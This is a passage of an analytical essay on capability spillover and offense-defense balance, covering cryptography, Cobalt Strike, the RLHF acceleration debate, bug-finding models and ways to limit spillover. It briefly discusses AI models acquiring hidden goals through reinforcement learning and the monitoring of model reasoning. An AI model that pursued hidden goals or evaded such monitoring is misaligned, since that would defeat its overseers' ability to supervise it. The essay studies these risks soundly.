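Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key first. In public-key cryptography, each person has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key that decrypts it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and others published RSA, the first widely used version, soon afterwards.

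The US government worried that enemies and criminals would use public-key cryptography to hide their communications. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency warned that publishing such research might break arms export laws, and the government restricted exports of strong encryption until around 2000. In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung described another danger, that criminals could encrypt a victim's files with a public key, keep the private key and demand money for it. Criminals now misuse the finished technology this way in ransomware attacks, which have forced many hospitals to cancel operations.

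The benefits are still much larger. Online banking and secure software updates depend on public-key cryptography, which lets a hospital's computers, for example, check that an update came from the manufacturer. Defenders have also had a mathematical advantage, because a longer key takes a little more computing to use but enormously more to break. This advantage lasts only while the underlying problems stay hard to solve, and recent discoveries by AI companies have made that less certain.

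Public-key cryptography is a rare case where we know something about what would have happened if Diffie and Hellman had not published the idea. James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had the idea by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks worked out a version of RSA in 1973. Governments would therefore have had the technology anyway. But GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, so banks and hospitals might have waited much longer for it.

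### Penetration-testing tools

Penetration testers attack a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Metasploit, first released in 2003, gives them a large collection of ready-made exploits. Cobalt Strike, released in 2012, helps them control the computers they have broken into. Its maker, now called Fortra, vets its customers, but criminals use pirated copies. In 2023 Microsoft said that ransomware gangs linked to these copies had carried out more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

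Many security testers say that published attack tools give small organisations a cheap way to practise against realistic attacks, and that managers often ignore a weakness until they see someone exploit it. PHP's maintainers gave one of their most dangerous flaws top priority only after there was a working exploit. Critics reply that a published tool saves criminals months of work, while many hospitals lack the staff to test themselves with it or to fix what they find.

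Without Cobalt Strike, criminals might have written equally good tools themselves. In 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and a group representing health organisations obtained a court order to shut down servers running pirated copies, and two years later Fortra reported that the number of such copies it observed had fallen by 80%. Some attackers switched to other tools, such as Sliver and Brute Ratel, but security professionals had written those too. Keeping Cobalt Strike off the market might have achieved little by itself, but if every developer releases a tool because criminals could use somebody else's, criminals will always have a professionally written tool available.

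### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The main model learns by trial and error to give answers that the second model rates highly. In 2017, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind published an early version that taught simple behaviours to simulated robots and game-playing programs. They wanted to teach AI goals that people find hard to write down.

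In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, and rivals rushed to catch up.

Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that safety researchers needed a working basic method before they could study how it failed or build something better, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He thought RLHF had earned AI companies little so far, because training a model to imitate good conversations would have given similar results, and that companies would eventually have adopted RLHF without safety researchers. He also argued that waiting might have made progress more sudden, because people would have noticed AI's potential later and then invested all at once. He guessed roughly that his years at OpenAI had brought powerful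 AI closer by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered in the comments that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that RLHF was mostly responsible. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success more to a convenient free website and to people's surprise at how much language models had already improved.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing when they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed the increase might bring human-level AI forward by one to two weeks. Habryka thought the $10 billion would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as typical AI investment, and later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. Applying both adjustments to Christiano's guess gives 4.5 to 15 weeks.

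Suppose RLHF caused the whole effect and also brought useful safety research forward by a year. The spillover ratio would be about 0.02 for an acceleration of one week and 0.29 for 15 weeks. For someone who sets *c* at 10, the research was worthwhile only if the ratio was below 0.1, so the answer depends on whether they use Christiano's numbers or Habryka's. With *c* at 2, it was worthwhile in either case.

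The evidence on whether imitation would have worked as well as RLHF is mixed. The main difference between two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT was that the later one used RLHF, and Christiano saw only a modest improvement. But commenters noted that the later model may also have had newer training data. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic early chatbot, which he considered commercially unviable. Sydney had apparently learned from example conversations without RLHF, but his argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

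Other critics were less concerned with the size of the effect. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* uses Christiano's post as its example of the argument that somebody else would soon have done the same work. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, expects the pattern to repeat because each new alignment technique makes more powerful AI acceptable to customers and governments. Nielsen thinks these techniques reduce the short-term risk of losing control of AI but bring forward a world in which many people can use it to cause great harm. Most alignment researchers seem to accept some spillover. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers in which about 70% rejected the idea that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities.

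### A reassessment in 2026

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, reopened the argument in *What just happened?* (2026). He cites an OpenAI test in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The test may overstate RLHF's benefit, because the small model had been trained on the preferences of people similar to the test's judges. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected RLHF to be too simple to work, but concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

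Ngo's best argument is that when safety researchers at one company said a rival would soon catch up, the people catching up were often safety researchers too. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, people who said they were working on alignment led much of the early development of chatbots. Geoffrey Irving, for instance, worked on RLHF at OpenAI, then moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. If all these researchers had held back, chatbots might have arrived noticeably later.

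This doesn't show how much later RLHF would otherwise have been found. Christiano pointed out that researchers with no connection to alignment invented the transformer and the pretraining method behind GPT, and they or others might well have found RLHF once language models were good enough.

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team (which works on supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge) replied to Ngo that the benefits also needed counting. Today's models mostly avoid doing the damage they are capable of. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor. Testing simple methods before complicated ones is normal science, and any progress in making AI reliable will also make it easier to sell.

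Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed this mostly to luck. Most of the more ambitious methods that RLHF was meant to lead to had never been developed. Ngo did not claim to know whether faster AI progress had been bad overall, and was more worried that researchers had been too ready to believe arguments that suited their careers. After this debate, the commercial acceleration is better established than it was in 2023, but the value of the safety research that came with it is as uncertain as before.

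### What can these histories prove?

People remember failures best. Suppose five of 100 defensive projects backfire badly. If historians write about all five failures but only five of the successes, half of the projects on record will have failed, although the true failure rate is 5%. The table above has a similar bias because it includes only technologies whose risks became well known.

Decisions not to build something leave even less of a record. In a comment on Ngo's post, a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague recalls that in early 2023 the group discussed two promising ways to make language models more capable. One was to give them space to reason before answering, and the other was to build software to help them act as agents. The group published neither idea and worked on other things, and the commenter says that such restraint earns almost no credit. Both ideas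 are now standard, so the group's restraint may not have delayed them much.

We also can't learn directly from these histories what would have happened otherwise. One reader of Ngo's earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, asked how the balance between alignment and capabilities would look if nobody had publicly worked on alignment. Another suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance, in which case the poor balance might not reflect any avoidable mistake. We can sometimes find partial evidence, such as GCHQ's secret discovery or the criminals who switched tools. We have no such evidence for RLHF, because the companies that might have served as a comparison employed many of the same people.

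Nuclear history may be an especially misleading guide to AI. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and that his remarks prompted at least two people to design plausible home-made bombs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to obtain. Even the CIRUS reactor could make only about 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, in a building that inspectors could visit.

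Software has no such bottleneck once it exists. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can easily copy them. The closest equivalent to plutonium is the specialised chips that companies need in huge numbers to train a leading model, but an attacker needs far fewer to run one. A published training method is even harder to contain. Spillover from AI could therefore spread faster than nuclear technology did and leave governments less to inspect. Software fixes spread just as easily, which is partly why OSS-Fuzz could help so many projects.

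Historical cases are more useful for testing general rules. Fuzz testing shows that a tool for finding weaknesses need not help attackers more than defenders, and the CIRUS reactor shows that a promise of peaceful use is not always enough. Correctly foreseeing a danger also doesn't settle what to do about it. The officials who worried about public-key cryptography were right that criminals would use it, but if they had suppressed it, hospitals would have lost one of their best ways to tell a genuine software update from a fake.

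## How can one judge whether a capability favours defence?

A research reactor, a fuzz tester and a new kind of encryption all looked protective or peaceful to their developers, but they had very different effects. Scholars of war and of AI have proposed several ways to predict whether a technology will help defenders more than attackers. Each is useful but gives the wrong answer in some cases.

### Who has the advantage, and can outsiders tell?

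In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why countries that only want to be safe so often end up in arms races. Part of his answer was the security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself, and its neighbours feel less safe and arm too. How severe the dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage (roughly, whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it) and whether countries can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Together these two variables give four possible worlds.

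| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Postures look alike | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but peaceful countries may all manage to be safe |
| Postures look different | Aggression is possible, but its targets get some warning | Doubly stable |

Forts are recognisably defensive because they cannot advance into a neighbour's territory. But a defensive weapon can make an attack possible if its owner also has an army. Anti-aircraft missiles seem as defensive as forts, since they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them, yet Jervis noted that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops.

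Alex Ray applies the four worlds to AI in *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Ray treats AI capabilities as offence and AI safety as defence, and thinks we are in the doubly dangerous world. Investing more in capabilities gives a company an advantage, and outsiders cannot reliably tell how a company divides its effort, since the two kinds of research may use very similar methods and experiments. Ray also finds it hard to imagine investment in safety giving a company the advantage, because appearing safe may be enough to attract recruits and partners.

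Ray admits that the analogy is weak. One problem is that a fort stops an army, but one company's safety research does not stop a rival's dangerous model. It is still useful to ask whether outsiders can tell defensive work from offensive work. A regulator that allowed work on bug finders but banned work on attack tools would need some way to check which of the two a company was doing.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) finds that civilian and military uses of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks, are hard to tell apart at every stage of development. Chips that run climate models can also run military simulations. An army could adapt a diagnostic model to sort battlefield casualties, or commercial delivery-planning software to supply its troops. When a company deploys a model, its policies and choice of partners give outsiders some further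 evidence.

Hickey also discusses the resources, including time, needed to convert a civilian system to military use. The more resources conversion takes, the easier it is to tell the two uses apart. Converting a bug finder into a tool for attackers takes almost none, whereas nobody can convert a finished proof into an attack.

A capability that is easy to convert to attack can still favour defence. Attackers and defenders use essentially the same tools for fuzz testing, but defenders have probably gained more from it.

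### What happens as both sides improve?

Jervis's other variable, whether offence or defence has the advantage, can change even if the technology stays the same. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If the defender has spent $1 million and the attacker needs to spend $3 million to win, the ratio is 3 to 1.

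Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio may change as both sides spend more. An invader can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. France might have done better if both countries had been able to spend twice as much.

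Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for zero days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and defenders do not. Suppose a program has *N* bugs. Attackers put in *A* units of effort and defenders *D*, where one unit finds one bug on average. The expected number of zero days is:

min(*N*, *A*) × [*N* − min(*N*, *D*)] / *N*

The first part is the number of bugs the attackers find, and the rest is the share that the defenders miss. If each side finds any given bug with probability *p*, the formula becomes:

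*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

For a program with 100 bugs, the results are:

- At *p* = 0.1, attackers find 10 bugs. Defenders have found one of these, which leaves 9 zero days.
- At *p* = 0.5, attackers find 50 and defenders have found half of them, which leaves 25.
- At *p* = 0.9, attackers find 90, but defenders have found 81 of these, which leaves 9.

Better bug finding therefore hurts defenders until each side finds half the bugs, and helps them after that. At first, the two sides mostly find different bugs. Later, few bugs remain that only one side knows about.

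The effort attackers need follows the same curve. To expect to find one zero-day, they need about 1.1 units when defenders put in 10, 2 units when defenders put in 50, and 10 units when defenders put in 90. In these three cases, defenders put in 9, 25 and 9 times as much effort as attackers.

The model helps to explain an old disagreement about whether looking for bugs is worthwhile. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defensive searches do little good, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same bugs. His argument holds at *p* = 0.1, where the defenders' work spoils only one of the attackers' 10 discoveries, but fails at *p* = 0.9, where it spoils most of them.

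Nobody knows the value of *p* for most software, and it probably varies widely. Defenders may already have found most of the bugs in curl that current tools can detect, since Mythos found only one more. The software in an old hospital scanner may never have been searched thoroughly, so the same improvement in bug finding could help curl's maintainers and hurt the hospital.

### Shared tools, new bugs and slow fixes

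The calculation assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new bugs, and that a bug becomes harmless as soon as defenders find it. Changing these assumptions can make the result much better or much worse.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that both sides may find the same bugs more often with automated tools than with human searches. Let *r* be the correlation between the two sides' discoveries, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both sides find exactly the same bugs. The number of zero days becomes *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.6, the peak falls from 25 to 10. The matching reports on PHP from Calif and OpenAI are some evidence of overlap, but one coincidence isn't enough to estimate *r*. Attackers could lower *r* by looking for bugs that the popular tools miss.

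New bugs have the opposite effect. If companies use AI to write more software as well as to search it, *N* may grow along with *p*. Suppose *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the number of bugs grows from 100 to 300. Attackers then have 27 zero days instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the long run clearly favours defenders only if they can find large majorities of their bugs and do so faster than new ones appear.

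That may be impossible with the way people write software today. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) describes the supply of bugs in complex software as effectively inexhaustible. If a system has a million bugs and each side finds 100 at random, the expected overlap is 0.01 bugs, so defenders would patch almost none of the bugs that attackers find. Judging by curl, it seems possible to exhaust the supply in some programs, at least for bugs that present tools can detect, but it may not be possible in a whole hospital network.

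For hospitals, slow fixes are likely to matter most. Suppose that each fix has reached a share *f* of hospitals by the time attackers strike. The number of bugs that attackers can use against a typical hospital is then:

*N* × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*)

The table compares these cases for a program with 100 bugs.

| Share of bugs each side finds (*p*) | Basic model | Shared tools (*r* = 0.6) | Half of hospitals have each fix (*f* = 0.5) |
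|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 10 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.6 | 49.5 |

In the last column, better bug finding never helps. It starts to help only once *p* passes 1/(2*f*), which is 0.5 if every hospital installs the fixes in time, 0.625 if 80% do, and 1 if half do. If fewer than half do, every improvement that reaches both sides makes the typical hospital less safe. The true situation may be worse, because attackers can use a published fix to learn about a bug they had not found.

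Faster progress in AI might get everyone past the dangerous middle of the curve sooner, but only if hospitals can also install fixes faster. If *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in one year instead of four while a fix still takes nine months to install, hospitals complete far fewer rounds of repairs before attackers have the best tools.

The two sides may also spread their effort differently. Withers worries about the cost of running the most capable AI models, which often do better when they work for longer. Suppose defenders have 90 units of effort and ten programs to protect, each with 100 bugs, so they put 9 units into each program. An attacker who also has 90 units puts them all into one program and gets about 82 zero days (90 × 0.91). If the tools were cheap enough for defenders to put 90 units into every program, the attacker would get only 9.

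Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. But attackers may always be able to spend more on a single target than its owner can. Defenders can partly make up for this by sharing what they learn, which is difficult for attackers because they have to work in secret.

### Where the pattern breaks down

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee that investment by both sides will first help attackers and then defenders:

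1. A defender who fully covers a weak point can stop an attack there.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every weak point.
3. At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find points that the defender has left poorly covered.
4. The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and has a real effect if it succeeds at even one.

Slow fixes break the first condition, because defenders may know about a bug and still be unable to stop attackers from using it. Missile defence is a counterexample for a different reason. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of success, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Then 10 missiles produce two hits on average, and 100 missiles produce 20, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker.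 The ship could escape this only by filling the air with so many interceptors that no missile could get through, and they would probably start hitting each other before then.

Biology may be a more important exception. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, suggest that companies with the strongest models could use them to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. In the bug model, if defenders find 90% of bugs and attackers find half, attackers have 5 zero days. But Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so heavily that even a better model gives too little protection. Even a vaccine designed in a day has to be tested and manufactured before it can protect anybody.

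A shift towards defence might not be an improvement. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two countries choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need many weapons to deter each other and the wars that still happen are large. When attack has a great advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and less damaging. A defensive technology could therefore make two hostile countries worse off if it only reduced the advantage of attack from great to moderate. The model seems less relevant to a hospital, which isn't deciding whether to launch attacks of its own.

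### Six factors for a particular AI system

Two systems with the same skills can have very different effects if, for example, one is open to everybody and the other is not. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, list six factors to examine:

- what the system can do, including the range of its skills and how good it is at each
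- who can use it, and in what ways
- how easily people can modify it or transfer its knowledge to other tasks
- how its developer releases it, and how easily it fits into other products
- what safeguards it has
- the social and technical setting in which people use it

Corsi and colleagues think AI is generally neutral between attack and defence, with some exceptions, and that a single system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. But they see a natural advantage for attackers in many uses of AI. For example, anyone can make a deepfake with fairly simple tools, but detecting deepfakes takes constant work and cooperation among many organisations.

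Their framework is a good checklist for a developer about to release a bug finder. It is less helpful to a funder choosing between projects, because most of the factors can work in either direction. For instance, Corsi and colleagues are right that easy access raises the risk of misuse, since criminals can use the tool, but it also lets a small hospital use it. OSS-Fuzz, which anyone can download, has helped maintainers fix thousands of flaws. A funder would need to know how much each factor matters in a particular case, and a checklist can't provide that.

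The factor closest to capability spillover is how easily a system's knowledge can be transferred. Corsi and colleagues are referring to someone compressing a model to run on a small device, or training it further for a new purpose. We can use this factor to assess what others might do with a bug finder after its release, but not how training it helped the developer's own AI research.

### Buterin's test

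Buterin's simpler standard is that d/acc technologies should be naturally better for building and protecting than for destroying, and should keep people safe whoever is in charge. One way to apply it is to ask whether the world would become safer if everybody had the tool, including criminals and a hostile government.

Cheap devices that detect viruses in the air clearly favour defence, because a criminal could do very little harm with one. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, filters and pocket testers end an outbreak within two months, with about 60% of people following simple precautions.

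The condition about who is in charge excludes some protective technologies. Buterin fears that when attack is easy, some group will offer to protect everyone and then keep power permanently. The central authority may also be the source of the danger. His example is gain-of-function research, which several governments funded and which may have caused the Covid pandemic. By this standard, a bug finder that only one company could run would be a doubtful defence even if it worked well, because the company would know about software flaws in every hospital that used it.

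But the condition can also count against good defences. OSS-Fuzz depends on a powerful company, Google, behaving well with the private bug reports. Publishing every report immediately would have given Google less power but also helped attackers.

The test also gives no clear answer for skills as general as programming. If everybody's AI becomes better at programming, hospitals get better software and criminals get better attack tools. To decide which effect is larger, we would need calculations like the one for bugs.

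### Does a technology have a balance at all?

Some scholars of cyber conflict think it is a mistake to ask which side a technology favours. Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* argues that the balance depends on the value of an operation as well as its cost, on how capable the organisations are, and on whether the target is physical. Slayton's 2017 policy brief for International Security, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, attributes the apparent advantage of attackers mainly to their simpler goals and to defenders' poor management. Asking about the balance makes sense only for a specific operation between specific adversaries.

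Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. The greatest expense was finding out how the centrifuges worked. Engineers often pass on this kind of knowledge in person without writing it down, so spies had to obtain much of it.

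AI could change this calculation. Withers notes that Stuxnet took years of intelligence-gathering and custom engineering because it had to work inside an isolated network with little outside help, and that a more adaptable AI system could make such attacks far more achievable. But Withers agrees with Slayton that the balance varies between pairs of attackers and defenders, and adds that it is "not predetermined". Governments and companies can influence it through the AI they develop and how they release it.

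The objection is largely correct. In the bug model, Mozilla and a small hospital might have the same software tools but very different values of *f*, because Firefox updates itself and the hospital's scanner does not. Better management could help the hospital more than a better bug finder would. Buterin suggests making equipment owners legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

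The technology still makes a difference. Even Slayton's argument relies partly on the general technical fact that causing precise physical damage is harder than breaking into a network. Other features, such as testing before release, proofs that remove whole classes of bugs, and automatic updates, help defenders in many kinds of organisations.

We can also judge which way a capability shifts the balance without knowing where the balance stood before. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that scholars tend to think cyberspace favours attackers but have reached no consensus. Without trying to settle that dispute, it examines how AI might shift the balance from its present position. Funders can't choose the starting point, so knowing the direction of the shift is enough for them.

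Slayton also observes that attack and defence require very similar skills, and therefore recommends that armed forces practise defence, which would keep them ready to attack without provoking their rivals. This overlap helps a government that wants both abilities, but it is a problem for anyone who wants defence without offence, because it is evidence that spillover occurs in people as well as in AI models.

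### Favouring defence and still causing harm

A capability can pass all these tests in its own field and still be a bad investment. Suppose a new bug finder raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 for both sides, and hospitals install every fix at once. The number of zero days falls from 25 to 9, which favours defence. But if the training also makes the company's models better at AI research, and fully automated AI research arrives three months earlier as a result, everyone has three months less to prepare for whatever that research makes possible.

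The criteria don't capture this because they concern who benefits from using a capability against a particular kind of attack. Spillover into AI research can bring forward dangers in fields where bug finding doesn't help. For example, a hospital with perfect software is still vulnerable to an engineered biological virus. In the model of the defenders' lead, the bug finder could have a spillover ratio well below 1 for cyberattacks and still bring forward another danger without bringing forward the defence against it.

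We should not expect the curve for bugs to apply to AI research either. Attackers can no longer use a bug once defenders fix it, but a reckless company can still use a better way to train models after a cautious company discovers it. The first of Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions therefore fails, and there may be no point at which further investment by both sides starts to favour the cautious one. Faster AI research could also produce better defences, as Bostrom hoped superintelligence would, but people would have less time to put them into use.

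Faster AI research may also weaken the defence itself, because companies may write more software, attackers may get stronger models sooner, and hospitals may have less time to install each fix. A bug finder that favoured defence when a funder approved it might no longer do so two years later.

The table below, which is the author's own synthesis, applies the criteria to theorem proving, formal verification and bug finding, using evidence available in December 2026. The last row deserves separate attention because a large spillover into AI research could outweigh favourable answers in all the other rows.

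| Question | Theorem proving | Formal verification | Bug finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders tell defensive from dangerous work? | Seldom, since one prover can serve safety research, code-breaking and AI research | Usually, because the specification shows what a proof is for | Seldom, until someone reports or exploits the bug |
| How costly is it to convert to harmful use? | Cheap, although few theorems are directly harmful | Impossible for most finished proofs, but cheaper for the skill of proving | Almost free |
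| Who gains as both sides improve? | Unclear, because defenders can replace weak ciphers but only slowly | Defenders, if they specify the right properties | Attackers at first, then defenders if fixes arrive quickly |
| Can people benefit without trusting the tool's owner? | Yes, if they can check the proofs | Yes, if they can check both the proof and the specification | Only partly, because the owner can keep bugs secret |
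| How much depends on the organisation? | A great deal, since someone has to turn theorems into safeguards | Less, because one proof can replace many fixes | A great deal, since someone has to install every fix |
| Is spillover into AI research likely? | Some is plausible, but nobody has measured it | Little from using existing tools, more from new ways to grade programs | Some is plausible through better programming, but nobody has measured it |

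## What can reduce spillover?

A funder who expects a defensive skill to spill over into AI research has options besides funding it as planned or abandoning it. The funder could pay for a different part of the project or a different kind of model. The developer could restrict who uses the result, and companies or governments could slow the dangerous work directly. These remedies act on different channels of spillover, so one that works well against criminals may do nothing about automated AI research.

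### Paying for applications and adoption

A funder can avoid most spillover by supporting new uses of an existing model without training it further. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt use "differential application development" to mean speeding up beneficial uses of AI without trying to shape the underlying technology. For example, a foundation might pay for a program that lists every device in a hospital, finds those missing a fix and books a time to install it. The program could use an existing language model to read manufacturers' notices. Because nobody trains the model further, the work doesn't improve its skills at other tasks. The hospital's maintenance schedule would also be of little use to a company trying to build better AI.

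Adoption can matter as much as a better AI model. In the bug model, when each side finds 90 of a program's 100 bugs, raising the share of hospitals that install each fix in time from 50% to 90% cuts the number of usable bugs from 49.5 to about 17, even if no one's AI improves.

Spillover can still happen through the software around a model. Li and colleagues' proof-search procedure more than doubled a general model's success rate on verification tasks without further training. Software that keeps a bug-finding agent working sensibly for three days might do the same for agents that run machine-learning experiments. Funders can avoid some of this spillover by paying only for the parts that hospitals need and AI companies don't, such as the device list. Markets are also less likely to supply those parts.

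### Favouring safer ways of building AI

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also discuss "differential paradigm development", which means helping safer-looking approaches to AI succeed. For example, developers could build an agent by surrounding a language model with ordinary software that passes it instructions and results, instead of training the whole agent end to end. People can then read the exchanges between the parts. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suspect that reinforcement learning, because it rewards behaviour, is more likely to give a model hidden goals than methods that put no direct pressure on its high-level planning.

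This remedy makes the resulting AI easier to supervise, though its skills can still transfer. If a bug-finding AI turned out to be good at AI research, people would have a better chance of noticing what it was doing.

Early support for a preferred approach could have lasting effects, because people build on what already exists. A funder could demonstrate impressive systems that use the approach, or publish tests of its strengths, such as a benchmark for honesty. Governments could subsidise it or tax the alternatives. But rich companies develop most of the dominant approaches, and competing with them is expensive. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it is more realistic to help a promising approach through its early stages than to sustain one that has failed to attract users.

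They also warn that advancing an approach might speed up AI overall more than advancing one application would. RLHF, which helped make chatbots popular, is a possible example. A safer approach spreads only if companies find it useful, and a useful approach tends to attract more investment.

### Promoting some skills and restricting others

A rival can undo a funder's choices by investing in whatever the funder avoided, so governments may need to act together. Most plans for an international AI project would put all of the most advanced AI development inside it. Forethought objects that this would hold back the most helpful skills along with the most dangerous. Forethought would instead give the project a monopoly only on training that both uses more than a set amount of computing power and aims at dangerous skills, such as automating AI research or producing engineered pathogens. Companies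 could still build and sell other advanced AI.

Governments would encourage helpful skills through grants, prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet). Forethought's candidates for this support include AI that tutors officials or helps rivals find agreements that benefit both. A country may gain when an adversary has such tools, because a treaty needs two willing sides.

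Forethought thinks governments could enforce the rule, because only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs. Inspectors could work inside those companies and test each model several times during training. However, spillover makes it risky to base the rule on a company's aims. For example, Surge AI's office-work training also made a model better at repairing software, so a company that honestly aims to build an office assistant could also produce a better AI researcher.

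Another version of the rule avoids this problem by banning any model that exceeds the computing threshold and meaningfully improves the automation of AI research. Forethought considers this version riskier because companies wouldn't need permission before training. One reader also doubted that anyone could clearly define which models to ban. By late 2026, AI companies were already delegating a lot of their research to general-purpose models, so a strict definition would probably cover products already on sale.

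### Can developers confine a skill to a narrow model?

Forethought hopes for systems that are superhuman in a few helpful fields, as chess and Go programs are at their games. Chess programs stay narrow because chess is a small, closed domain, and they can master it without learning to read text or write exploits. A bug finder, however, has to understand programs that thousands of people wrote for many purposes, and much of what it needs to know is useful for other work.

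Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, even after training on 300 million tokens of dangerous text. But a filtered model could still use the missing information if the prompt included it.

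This method suits facts that appear in few documents. Skill at attacking software would be much harder to filter out if, as Anthropic says, it comes from general ability at coding and reasoning. Skill at AI research presents the same problem. In Ren, Wang and colleagues' experiments, even practice at a simple number game made a model better at programming, and leaving long reasoning out of mathematics training removed most of the gain in programming but also most of the intended gain in mathematics.

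Developers can restrict what a model produces for its users more easily than they can restrict what it is able to do. A proving service could accept a program and a specification, and return either a checked proof or nothing. Customers couldn't use it to get an exploit or help with a training run. But the company running the service would still hold the full model, and anyone who stole the weights could train it for other work.

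### Giving defenders access first

Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier, or in stronger form, than others. A detailed scheme from 2025 offers AI developers three approaches:

- Promote access to lower-risk skills, for example by releasing a model openly and helping defenders to adopt it.
- Manage access to riskier skills by checking who the users are and giving trusted ones more freedom.
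- Deny access by default to the most dangerous skills, such as those that would let a poorly funded gang attack like a national intelligence agency, and make exceptions for a few defenders.

To choose between them, a developer rates the model's skills from 0, for no ability, to 6, for the ability of a well-resourced state. If the model rates 2 at one skill and 5 at another, the developer should plan for a 5. The scheme also pairs skills that attackers want with skills that defenders want:

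| Area | Use in attack | Use in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Researching a target | Monitoring one's own systems and outside threats |
| Building tools | Writing malware and other attack software | Writing and automating security software |
| Using tools | Carrying out the routine steps of an attack | Running security tools and controls |
| Concealment | Staying hidden during and after an attack | Detecting intruders and responding to them |
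| Ways in | Exploiting software flaws or deceiving staff | Writing secure software and removing weak points |

The overlap is closer in some rows than in others. An agent that maps a hospital's network does almost the same job for attackers and defenders. An agent that only raises an alarm when it notices an intruder is harder to use in an attack, although attackers could use it to practise staying hidden. A developer could therefore give the alarm agent to many more people than the mapping agent.

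The scheme gives priority to organisations whose work protects others, such as makers of operating systems. When one of them fixes a flaw, hospitals that have never used the AI model can benefit. These organisations also tend to have better security than most, which matters because thieves will want their access to the model.

### Project Glasswing

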